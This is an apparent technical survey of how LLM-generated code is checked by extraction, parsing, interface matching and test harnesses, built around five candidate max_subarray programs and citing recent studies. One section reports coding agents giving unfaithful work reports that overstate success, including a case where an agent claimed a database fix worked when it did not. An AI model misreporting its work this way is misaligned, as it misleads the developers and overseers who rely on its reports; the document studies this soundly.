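# Checking LLM-generated code by parsing, interface matching and test execution

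## What is checked, and why the program is not trusted

Large language models can write a program from a description in ordinary language, but the program has to be checked before anyone relies on it. The specification is what the task asks of the program, usually some prose with a few examples. To check the code, called the candidate program, evaluation software usually extracts it from the model's reply and makes sure that it is a valid program with the expected entry point. The software then runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. These checks can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one, so each result needs interpreting.

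### A task and five candidates

The running example in this section specifies a function named `max_subarray` that takes a non-empty list of up to 200,000 integers and returns the largest sum of any non-empty contiguous run. The task includes one sample, in which the input `[-2,1,-3,4,-1,2,1,-5,4]` gives 6, the sum of the run 4, -1, 2, 1. Suppose five LLM replies yield five candidate programs.

Candidate A stops in the middle of a line, as happens when a reply hits its length limit:

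```python
def max_subarray(nums):
    best = cur = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur +
```

Candidate B has a sound method and the wrong name:

```python
def solve(nums):
    best = cur = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

Candidate C starts its best sum at 0:

```python
def max_subarray(nums):
    best = cur = 0
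    for x in nums:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

Candidate D adds up every possible run:

```python
def max_subarray(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        total = 0
        for j in range(i, len(nums)):
            total += nums[j]
            best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

Candidate E is B under the right name:

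```python
def max_subarray(nums):
    best = cur = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

In E, `cur` holds the largest sum of a run ending at the current element. That run either extends the best run ending one place earlier or starts afresh, so E takes the `max` of the two and needs only one pass through the list. C works the same way but never returns less than 0. This is correct if the list contains a zero or a positive number, because the right answer is then at least 0. If every number is negative, C is wrong. For `[-3,-1,-2]`, it returns 0 instead of -1. D is right on every list, but on a list of 200,000 numbers its inner loop runs about 20 billion times, which takes over half an hour at ten million steps a second.

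### From comparing text to running code

Evaluators once normally compared the text of each candidate with that of a known good program. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, gives higher scores to output that shares more short sequences of words with a reference, and CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow. Suppose E is the reference, C differs from it in two short expressions, and D has a completely different structure. A measure of textual overlap will rank C above D, even though only D always returns the right answer.

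Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, computed BLEU scores, which measure textual similarity to a reference solution, for programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The researchers instead ran each program on unit tests, small pieces of code that call a function and check what it returns, as a few earlier projects had done. They argued for this method partly because human developers also judge code this way. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed its tests.

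Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts success rates on HumanEval at over 95%, so the benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. The scoring method outlived it. To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, Chen and colleagues generated *n* programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

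$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* all fail. The formula accounts for sampling exactly but does not correct for bad tests, since *c* counts every program that passed, whether or not it is correct. If C passes the tests, it raises the score as much as E does.

Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, uses "executable specification" for any runnable artifact that turns a program's behaviour into a usable signal. Tests are the most familiar kind. They fall between prose, which is ambiguous and machines cannot check directly, and formal contracts, which are precise but take expertise and money to write.

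### Why neither the look of the code nor its author's word will do

Running code takes effort, and somebody has to supply the tests. Reading the program, or asking the model that wrote it whether it is correct, would take less effort.

A reader can wrongly accept a program like C, which is tidy, has the right name and resembles a well-known algorithm. Jain traces such faulty programs to training. Models learn from enormous amounts of static source code, which rarely comes with a record of what happened when it ran, so they can write a plausible function that crashes on its first input.

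The model's own probabilities seem to be a weak guide to whether its program is correct. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 23 measures of uncertainty on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed 17 of the measures from the generated programs and 6 from the prompt alone, then scored each by how often it ranked a failing program as riskier than a passing one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1, and none of the 23 scored above 0.70. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that rely heavily on software libraries, one of the models (CodeLlama) was on average slightly *more* confident in the programs that failed, at 0.956 per token against 0.943. None of the programs in its most confident tenth passed. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry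 over, but the reason behind them probably does. A token's probability reflects how usual the text is in its context, so a line as common as setting a running total to 0 can get a high probability even when it is wrong.

When an agent (a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps) reports that its work is complete, the report is only weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models chains of large programming jobs, graded every step with a separate verifier, and classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. Steps that an agent reported as complete without naming any shortcoming succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 35% for all steps. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study (74% compared with 57%), than for Grok 4.7, the weakest (18% compared with 14%).

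False reports are also common outside benchmarks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or unsupported by the agent's own records. Of 339 other claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change would create the missing database tables before anything queried them. The agent had made the change, but the routine discarded every SQL statement because each chunk of SQL began with a comment. The user discovered this after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

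Many agents test their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent's tests reflect its own reading of the specification, so they confirm a misreading. For example, the model behind candidate C may have assumed that an empty run counts, with sum 0. It would then write a test that expects 0 for `[-3,-1,-2]`, and C would pass.

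A fresh reviewer helps less than one might expect, at least if it is the same model that wrote the code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct. Another agent built on the same model had written the patch. The reviewers could explore the repository but not change it.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
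|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex they fell about as much on good patches as on bad ones, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. Changing the reviewer may not remove the bias either, because *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models are more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people.

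Most of this evidence concerns long jobs in large codebases, where failure is common. A current model usually gets a five-line function right, so its assurance that the function works is usually right too. But the assurance adds information only if the model is less likely to give it when the function is wrong, and the studies give little reason to expect that.

### The order of the checks

The checks run in a fixed order, since most of them need what an earlier one produced:

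1. Extract the candidate program from the reply, which may also contain explanations, several code blocks or an abandoned first attempt.
2. Parse it, that is, confirm that it obeys the grammar of the programming language.
3. Match the interface. The interface contract is the form in which the program must be callable: a named function, a class with named methods, or a program that reads standard input and writes standard output.
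4. Run it on test inputs. The execution contract sets the conditions, such as module names, available packages, and limits on time and memory.
5. Compare each output with the expected one.
6. Decide, from all the results together, whether to accept the program.

The harness is the evaluator's own program that loads the candidate, runs it on the tests and records the result. The candidate also can't be trusted to run safely, because generated code may damage the machine, by accident or otherwise. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, a sealed environment, to run theirs.

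Tests differ in who can see them and in where their answers come from. Sample tests, also called public tests, are the few examples in the task statement. Hidden tests are not shown to the model, and they decide the final verdict. The oracle is whatever supplies or judges the expected output for an input. Often it is a reference solution, a program that the evaluator accepts as correct and runs to produce the answers. For a tiny input, a slow, simple method can replace the reference solution. For example, the list `[-3,-1,-2]` has only six contiguous runs, so anyone can write out their sums and see that the largest is -1. A test built this way is a small oracle test. The comparator is the rule that decides whether the actual output matches the expected one. For `max_subarray` it can be equality of two integers, but many tasks need a more forgiving rule.

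An evaluator normally designs this sequence by hand. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead uses a language model to learn a small set of checks from labelled answers to LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

### False accepts and false rejects

A check can produce a false accept, when a wrong program passes, or a false reject, when a correct program fails. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. Both terms depend on what "correct" means, and B and D show that the word needs a definition. Here, a program is correct if its method gives the right answer for every list that the task permits. By this definition, B, D and E are correct, C is wrong, and A is not a program.

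| Candidate | Correct? | Result on the sample | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Never runs | Parsing |
| B | Yes | Never runs | Interface match |
| C | No | 6, pass | A test list with only negative numbers |
| D | Yes | 6, pass | A long test list with a time limit |
| E | Yes | 6, pass | Nothing, if the harness and tests are sound |

If the sample is the only test, C is a false accept. B is a false reject, and so is D when a long list makes it exceed the time limit. The harness has not malfunctioned by rejecting B and D, because the task specified the function's name and the size of the list, and an evaluator who needs code that works as delivered is right to reject both. But these rejections do not show that the model lacks a correct method for finding the largest sum.

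Most checks are much better at avoiding one of these errors than the other. Parsing is an extreme case. If the code is complete as extracted and the parser is for the right version of the language, a syntax error proves that the program cannot run. A successful parse shows almost nothing, since both C and E parse. The sample is similarly one-sided, because a candidate that runs properly and returns 5 on it is wrong, but one that returns 6 might still be C. Larger hidden suites reduce this imbalance but don't eliminate it.

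LLMs can also reject correct programs more often than they accept buggy ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge, without running any code, whether programs met their specifications. Each task had a correct and a buggy version, so both error rates could be measured. On MBPP, a set of introductory Python problems, GPT-4o accepted only 3.7% of the buggy programs but rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, false accepts fell to zero and false rejects rose to 74.1%.

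With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, these rates mean that about 95% of the programs GPT-4o accepted under the plain prompt were correct, as were 27% of those it rejected. Under the stricter prompt, every accepted program was correct, but so were 43% of the rejected ones. A team that merges code without further review might prefer the stricter prompt, even though it rejects more correct programs. But anyone using it to measure how often a model writes correct code would get a severe underestimate, because it misses about three quarters of the correct programs.

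## Extracting the code from the reply and parsing it

The first two checks are extraction and parsing. Extraction mistakes count against the model because a correct program damaged during extraction will fail the later checks.

### Finding the code

Most models put code in a fenced block, a Markdown convention for marking text as code. A line of three backticks, often followed by the name of the language, opens the block, and a line with only three backticks closes it. Suppose a model replies to the `max_subarray` task like this:

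```text
 1  Adding up every run gives a simple solution:
 2  ```python
 3  def max_subarray(nums):
 4      (the rest of candidate D)
 5  ```
 6  That is too slow for long lists. This version needs one pass:
 7  ```python
 8  def max_subarray(nums):
 9      (the rest of candidate E)
10  ```
11  You can call it like this:
12  ```python
13  print(max_subarray([-2, 1, -3, 4]))
14  ```
```

The reply contains the right program, but several common rules miss it. Taking the first or the longest block yields D, which is too slow. Taking the last block yields only the `print` line. Joining all three blocks works here because in Python the second definition of `max_subarray` replaces the first, but many other languages treat a duplicate definition as an error. A rule that takes the last block defining the required function would pick E. Evaluators use different rules. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and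 When It Hurts* (2026) uses the longest Python block, while Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, uses the last block.

If the fences are missing or unbalanced, the harness has to separate code from prose line by line. The extractor in *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) scores each line, adding points for keywords, operators, brackets and a final semicolon, and subtracting them for bullets, numbering and phrases that typically open an explanation.

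An extractor can also remove too much. The prompt for HumanEval problem 50 includes a helper function. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) reports that an evaluator sometimes left this helper out when it extracted a complete target function. A correct answer that calls the helper will then crash.

### How much the extraction rule changes the score

Kowalczuk and colleagues asked eight open models to translate programs from one language to another. They extracted the code from the same replies in four ways and ran the tests each time. The table gives the percentage of correct translations for four of the models.

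| Model | Delete fence lines | Also delete known prose openings | Assume a fixed fence format | Score each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |

Across all eight models, line scoring raised the average by 7.31 points compared with deleting the fence lines, a relative gain of about 53%. It also changed the ranking, with Dolphin-Mixtral slightly ahead of Codestral in the first column of scores but at less than half of Codestral's score in the last. Llama 3's zero comes from a prompt that ended with an opening fence. The extractor relied on the model continuing immediately with code, but some models began with a remark.

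These models are old and often ignored formatting instructions. When replies are more regular, the choice of extraction rule may hardly matter. Fetanat tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that 33.10% of its answers parsed when the harness took the last fenced block, and 33.12% when it accepted an answer if any of its blocks parsed. When the harness tried to parse the whole reply without extracting the code, 0.04% parsed.

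Specifying the output format in the prompt can make replies more consistent. In *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), this raised the share of replies matching the extractor's pattern from 52.50% to 95.45%. But only 92.73% of replies yielded code, because some of the matched text was prose.

Returning a program inside JSON, a common data format, can also damage it. Each line break has to appear as the two characters `\n`, but some models escape the backslash again, so the decoded program has a literal `\n` where a new line should start. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that pass rates fell almost to zero unless the harness corrected this. Stray Unicode characters are a smaller problem. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) removed them before testing because they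 caused syntax errors in otherwise working programs.

As with B's wrong name, the decision to make such repairs depends on whether the evaluator wants to test the method or the code as delivered. *Compound Prompt Constraints* records which extraction method each reply needed, so readers can tell formatting failures from reasoning failures.

### Fences inside fences

Even a well-designed extractor fails if the reply marks its code blocks incorrectly. Under CommonMark, the standard specification of Markdown, a fenced block ends at the first fence that uses the same character, is at least as long as the opening fence, and has no text after it. If a model wraps a whole tutorial in three backticks and includes a Python example that also uses three, the example's opening fence is treated as text because it is followed by the word `python`. The example's closing fence then ends the tutorial's block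 early. Using four backticks around the tutorial would prevent this.

In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) ran three extractors, including one that used a full Markdown parser, on replies with code fence collisions. The extractors failed to recover the intended code in at least 99.8% of cases, compared with 1% to 2% on plain documents with sound fences.

The prompts in that test were designed to provoke collisions. Lee and Kang also took 248 requests for Markdown documents from logs of real conversations and gave them to 16 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Only 1.97% of the replies had a boundary error. The rate was 17.5% when the model wrapped its whole reply in a fence and 0.77% when it did not. A reply to a request for a single function seldom needs nested fences, so the problem is probably rarer still in ordinary coding benchmarks.

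Python's triple-quoted strings have the same weakness because their opening and closing marks are identical. When the task called for literal triple quotes inside such a string, none of the programs from Qwen3.6-27B parsed, and only 26.7% of those from GLM-4.7 did.

### Detecting a truncated reply

A model may reach its limit on tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text, before it finishes a reply. The software that serves the model normally reports why each reply ended, and the value `length` means that the reply reached the limit. Candidate A's text also shows that it was cut off, because its last line has an unclosed bracket and no operand after the plus sign. Its reply would probably lack a closing fence too. An extractor that requires a closing fence finds no code in such a reply, while one that reads to the end finds A and passes it to the parser, which rejects it.

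The text alone is not always enough. Suppose candidate E loses only its last line:

```python
def max_subarray(nums):
    best = cur = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
```

This code is valid Python, but it computes the right answer and then returns `None`. That looks like an ordinary bug unless the harness has recorded why the model stopped generating.

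A low token limit can sharply reduce a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only the limit while running Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the answers and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.18%. The same can happen with code, especially when a model reasons at length before writing the program. Lee and Kang excluded truncated replies, which made up as much as 15.3% of a model's output on the real requests. That is reasonable for studying how models place fences, but excluding truncated replies from a benchmark of correctness may inflate the score of a model that reaches the limit on the hardest tasks.

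### From text to a syntax tree

Parsing has two steps. The parser first splits the text into small units such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. It then fits these units to the rules of the language's grammar and builds a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program nest. For the line `cur = max(x, cur + x)` in candidate E, the tree looks like this:

```text
Assignment
├── target: name cur
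└── value: call
    ├── function: name max
    └── arguments
        ├── name x
        └── addition
            ├── name cur
            └── name x
```

The parse tree omits comments and most spacing but keeps the order and grouping of the operations. Candidate A ends right after a plus sign, where the grammar requires something to add, so the parser can't build a tree and reports a syntax error.

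Python's standard library function `ast.parse` parses code into an abstract syntax tree. The built-in function `compile` also works out which variables belong to which function and produces bytecode, the instructions that the Python interpreter executes. Neither function runs the program.

The difference between `ast.parse` and `compile` matters when a benchmark supplies the first line of a function and the model writes the rest. Suppose the harness takes the body of E and removes its indentation, but doesn't put the first line back. The text then ends with `return best`. `ast.parse` accepts this because the return statement has the right form, but `compile` rejects it because the statement is outside any function. The harness caused this error, and restoring the first line and the indentation would repair the program. *How code helps different tasks?* found some failing programs that compiled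 once the missing indentation was restored, but rightly did not count them as correct, since nobody had run the repaired versions.

Some harnesses use looser methods. Tree-sitter, a parser common in code editors, must handle half-typed programs, so it always returns a tree and marks the parts it cannot parse as errors. An evaluator who checks only that a tree came back will accept everything. An even cruder method counts opening and closing brackets. The table shows how the four methods treat five short texts under Python 3. For tree-sitter, "accepts" means that it returns a tree without error marks.

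| Text | `ast.parse` | `compile` | Tree-sitter | Bracket count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unindented body of E without its first line | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `print "done"` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `print(":)")` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| E without its last line | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

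The line `print "done"` is valid in Python 2 and invalid in Python 3. Tree-sitter's Python grammar covers both versions, so a parse without errors does not show that the installed interpreter can run the line. The bracket counter rejects `print(":)")` because it counts the bracket inside the string.

`ast.parse` and `compile` can also give the wrong result if they come from the wrong version of Python. Python 3.9 rejects a correct program that uses the `match` statement, which was added in version 3.10. In Python 2, the line `except ValueError, TypeError:` catches a `ValueError` and stores it under the name `TypeError`. Versions 3.0 to 3.13 reject the line, and version 3.14 accepts it but catches either kind of error. The harness should therefore parse a program with the same Python version that will run it.

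### What a successful parse proves

A successful parse proves that the text belongs to the grammar of one version of the language. This is a low bar. An empty file passes `ast.parse`, and so does the one-word reply `Sure`, which Python reads as the name of a variable. Longer programs can pass with several faults at once:

```python
import fastsums

def max_subarray(nums):
    return fastsums.best(numbers) + "0"
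```

If no package named `fastsums` exists, the import will fail as soon as the program starts. Even with a working package, the function would crash when called because `numbers` is undefined. Changing `numbers` to `nums` would fix that error, but the function would still fail when it tried to add text to a number. `compile` accepts the program because Python checks for these errors only when the code runs.

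A failed parse is much more informative than a successful one, provided that the extraction and the language version are right. Fetanat regenerated answers from two fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models whose earlier answers were almost all valid Python. Of the new answers, 63% from one model and 67% from the other did not parse, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. The cause is unknown, but it was not truncation. Only one of the worse model's 36,051 invalid answers ended in unfinished code, as an answer cut off by a length limit would.

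A larger language model that graded the answers without running them approved 60.56% of those 36,051. With 128 attempts per problem, it accepted at least one answer on 96.44% of the problems, almost the same as for the undamaged base model (97.15%). Requiring the approved answer to parse lowered the figure to 66.51%, and running the tests lowered it to 28.27%. Some of those test failures came from prompts that did not give the function name, but the order of the three checks, from most to least lenient, is clear. Parsing takes very little compute and catches damage that reading the code can miss, but many programs that parse still fail the tests.

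Fetanat then added one extra bracket to nearly all of a sample of the base model's answers. None of the altered answers could run any longer, but the grader still approved 60.2% of them, down from 84.1% before the change.

### Compilers and type checkers

In a statically typed language, the compiler must determine what kind of value each expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. It therefore checks more than grammar before a program runs, and rejects undeclared names, missing fields and arguments of the wrong type.

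*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A function converts some text to a number called `num` and later calls `parseInt(num, 10)`. The grammar allows the call, but the type checker rejects it because `parseInt` takes text. Across the open models tested in the paper, on average 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors.

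The same example shows how a type check can reject working code. Without its type annotations, the call runs in JavaScript, which converts the number back to text. The Go compiler also rejects any program with an unused import or variable, even if the program would otherwise give the right answers.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies programs in four languages that failed to compile. The table gives the main error types as a share of each language's compilation errors under a plain prompt.

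| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Breach of Rust's memory ownership rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

C and C++ programs have to import even basic features, while Java and Rust load many of them automatically. This helps explain the first row. In a typical C++ case, the program used the type `uint32_t` without including the file that defines it. The classification has no category for pure syntax errors, so it cannot show how common they were. The shares also vary greatly between models. Missing imports made up 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 C++ errors, but only one of 102 for the newer gpt-oss-120b.

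A program can pass these checks and still be incorrect. When Mündler and colleagues forced models to write only well-typed code, compilation errors fell by more than half, both in writing new programs and in translating existing ones, but the number of correct programs rose by only between 3.5% and 5.5%.

Python programmers can add type annotations and check them with a separate tool. Running such a tool on the five candidates would achieve little, because none of them has annotations and Mypy, a popular checker, skips the bodies of unannotated functions by default.

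### How often models write invalid code

Syntax errors are now rare in popular languages. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) found no compile-time errors in Python or JavaScript from any model it tested. *CodeEval* (2026) reports an average syntax error rate of 1.8% in Python, and 7.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In an audit of answers to HumanEvalPlus, an extension of HumanEval with more tests, every extracted module compiled.

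Python's low rate of compilation errors is partly due to how little the language checks before a program runs. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' study, fewer than 0.2% of Codestral's translations into Python failed to compile, but 31.6% crashed when run. For Go, 34.2% failed to compile. A misspelled name counts as a compilation error in Go but as a crash in Python, so differences in compilation errors between languages reflect the compilers more than the models.

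The same caution applies to older, alarming figures. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) submitted answers in 12 programming languages from nine small open models to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Compile errors made up 63.25% of the failures, but that figure includes type errors and missing names, and would probably also include any program that the extractor damaged.

Newer models do better even on unusual notations. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had models write annotations that a program verifier could check. Grammar, name and type errors together affected 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) found that only 41.43% of GPT-5's "syntax errors" in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, involved invalid characters or symbols.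 Most of the others concerned declarations and types.

LLMs still do poorly in languages with very little training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on languages invented as curiosities. Nearly all its attempts in Whitespace (whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks) and Unlambda failed before they could run. Most of its Brainfuck programs parsed but gave wrong answers.

### Checking imports

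An import check collects the names of imported modules from the syntax tree and looks them up, which can reveal packages that the model invented. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked 199,840 Python and JavaScript answers from five frontier models against the two languages' public package registries. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers named a package that did not exist. Commercial models had about the same rate in 2024, so invented packages have not declined the way syntax errors have.

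The lookup can reject correct imports and accept invented ones. A module may have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, `import yaml` needs the PyYAML package. An earlier version of the same study listed 26 correct imports as inventions for this reason. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, Python's registry, as low-quality packages or lookalikes, so a check for existence accepts them. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent and fill the packages with malware. A harness avoids these problems if it looks up modules in the fixed set of packages that the execution contract provides and never installs a package because a model named it.

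### Similarity to a reference is a different measurement

CodeBLEU also uses syntax trees, but it measures similarity to a reference and does not test whether a program is valid. It adds up four scores, each with a weight that the evaluator chooses:

$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,B+\beta\,B_w+\gamma\,M_{\text{tree}}+\delta\,M_{\text{flow}}$$

Here *B* is the ordinary BLEU score, and *B<sub>w</sub>* is a version that gives more weight to the language's keywords. *M*<sub>tree</sub> is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's tree. *M*<sub>flow</sub> is the corresponding share for data flow, meaning which values each variable depends on.

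With E as the reference, C still gets a higher tree score than D, because C shares most of E's subtrees. Even A scores above zero, because its text matches most of E's first four lines and the standard implementation of CodeBLEU uses tree-sitter, which builds a partial tree for broken code.

Parsing makes no such comparison. It rejects A. B, C, D and E parse, and they also compile and have no imports, so they go on to the next check. B's syntax tree does contain a clue to its fault, because the only function it defines is named `solve`.

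## Matching the function, class or input/output interface

Candidate B parses, but a harness that calls `max_subarray` cannot run it. The interface contract covers what the harness looks for in a program, how it passes the input and where it collects the answer. A mismatch in any of these can make a correct algorithm fail every test.

### How a harness calls the program

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of programming problems with a harness that handles all three forms of contract (functions, classes and scripts). *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version of that harness with some edge cases fixed. Of its 511 problems, 235 come from LeetCode, which supplies starter code for the model to complete, and 276 come from the contest sites AtCoder and Codeforces, where programs read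 and write text.

| Form | What the APPS harness looks up | How the input arrives | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named function | The required name in the loaded module | Arguments, by position | Return value |
| Class | The required method on a `Solution` object | Arguments, by position | Return value |
| Script | Nothing of the candidate's own | Text on a simulated standard input | Captured standard output |

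APPS keeps the tests for each problem in a small record. For `max_subarray` with its one sample, the record would look like this:

```json
{"fn_name": "max_subarray",
 "inputs": [[[-2, 1, -3, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4]]],
 "outputs": [6]}
```

If the record has an `fn_name`, the prompt specifies "Call-Based format" and the harness calls a function or method. Otherwise, the prompt specifies "Standard Input format" and the harness treats the candidate as a script. The three opening brackets start the list of tests, the list of arguments for the first test, and the first argument, which is itself a list.

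With the timing and error handling taken out, the call-based branch amounts to four lines:

```python
module = load(common_imports + candidate)
target = module.Solution() if "class Solution" in candidate else module
method = getattr(target, fn_name)
answer = method(*inputs)
```

B fails on the third line because the module has no attribute with the required name. The star in the fourth line unpacks the list of arguments into the function's parameters in order, so the parameter names don't matter and `def max_subarray(a)` also works. A function that requires a second argument passes the lookup but crashes on every call.

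The harness can also drop arguments. JSON allows only text as dictionary keys, so when the first argument is a dictionary, the harness tries to turn its keys back into integers. If that succeeds, it replaces the argument list with that dictionary alone. A correct function that needs a dictionary with integer keys and a second argument then crashes because it never receives the second argument.

The block of common imports also affects the verdict. *Code Evaluation*, a documentation page for a harness that follows HumanEval's format, gives the example of a `greatest_common_divisor` function that the harness will mark as incorrect because the function calls `math.gcd` without importing `math`. The APPS harness would pass the same function because it imports `math` itself.

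For a class, the harness creates a single `Solution` object and uses it for every test. This can trip up a program that stores its working in the object:

```python
class Solution:
    def __init__(self):
        self.best = float("-inf")

    def max_subarray(self, nums):
        cur = 0
        for x in nums:
            cur = max(x, cur + x)
            self.best = max(self.best, cur)
        return self.best
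```

The first call always returns the right answer. If the first test is `[4]` and the second is `[-3,-1,-2]`, the second call on the same object returns 4 instead of -1, because `self.best` still holds the earlier result. The program would be correct if the contract guaranteed a new object for each test. The contract has to specify whether tests share an object, and starter code with only a class and a method name doesn't.

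Some classes don't fit this form because the record has room for only one method name. For example, a task might ask for a cache with one method to store values and another to retrieve them, and a test would have to call the methods in a particular order. Jain and colleagues left out problems that require constructing data structures, since input-output examples are a poor way to grade them.

For a script, the harness indents the candidate's code and places it inside a function named `code`. It then replaces standard input with the test's text, calls `code` and captures whatever the program prints. The harness always finds `code` because it defined the function itself. Suppose candidate E, which only defines `max_subarray`, is submitted for a task that requires a script. E loads without error but prints nothing, so it fails as a wrong answer.

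A script's contract also includes the layout of the text. Many contest problems put the length of the list on the first line and the list on the second. A program that expects the list on the first line would read the sample as the one-element list `[9]` and print 9. The usual interface checks would miss this, since the program reads input and prints a number.

Moving a script into a function can break correct programs:

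- Many Python scripts start their work under the line `if __name__ == "__main__":`. The harness does not load the candidate as the main program, so the condition is false and the script prints nothing.
- A script may set `total = 0` at the top and update it from a helper function that declares `global total`. Inside `code`, the first `total` becomes a local variable, so the helper cannot find it and crashes.
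- Contest programmers often read large inputs through `sys.stdin.buffer`, which is faster. The simulated input has no `buffer`, so these programs crash as well.

All three scripts would run normally from the command line. They fail because of how the harness simulates a script, and an evaluator can avoid these failures by running each file as a separate process with real input and output.

### Text patterns, syntax trees and loaded objects

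An evaluator can check the interface before running any tests, so that a missing function does not end up among the wrong answers. There are three common ways to do it. For `max_subarray`, they could work as follows:

- A text pattern searches the source for `def max_subarray(`.
- A syntax-tree check parses the code and looks for a top-level function definition with that name and one parameter.
- A loading check runs the file's top-level code, then asks Python whether the module has a callable `max_subarray` whose signature accepts one argument.

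The table applies them to variants of B and E. The last row refers to a decorator, a function that takes another function and returns a replacement for it:

```python
import functools

def with_limit(f):
    @functools.wraps(f)
    def wrapper(nums, limit):
        return f(nums[:limit])
    return wrapper

@with_limit
def max_subarray(nums):
    (the rest of candidate E)
```

| Program | Usable as `max_subarray(nums)`? | Text pattern | Syntax tree | Loading |
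|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plus the comment `# same as def max_subarray(nums)` | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| B plus the line `max_subarray = solve` | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| E plus the line `max_subarray = max_subarray([1, -2, 3])` | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| E plus a last line that reads a list with `input()` and prints its answer | Yes, if the file can load | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
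| E with the decorator `with_limit` | No | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

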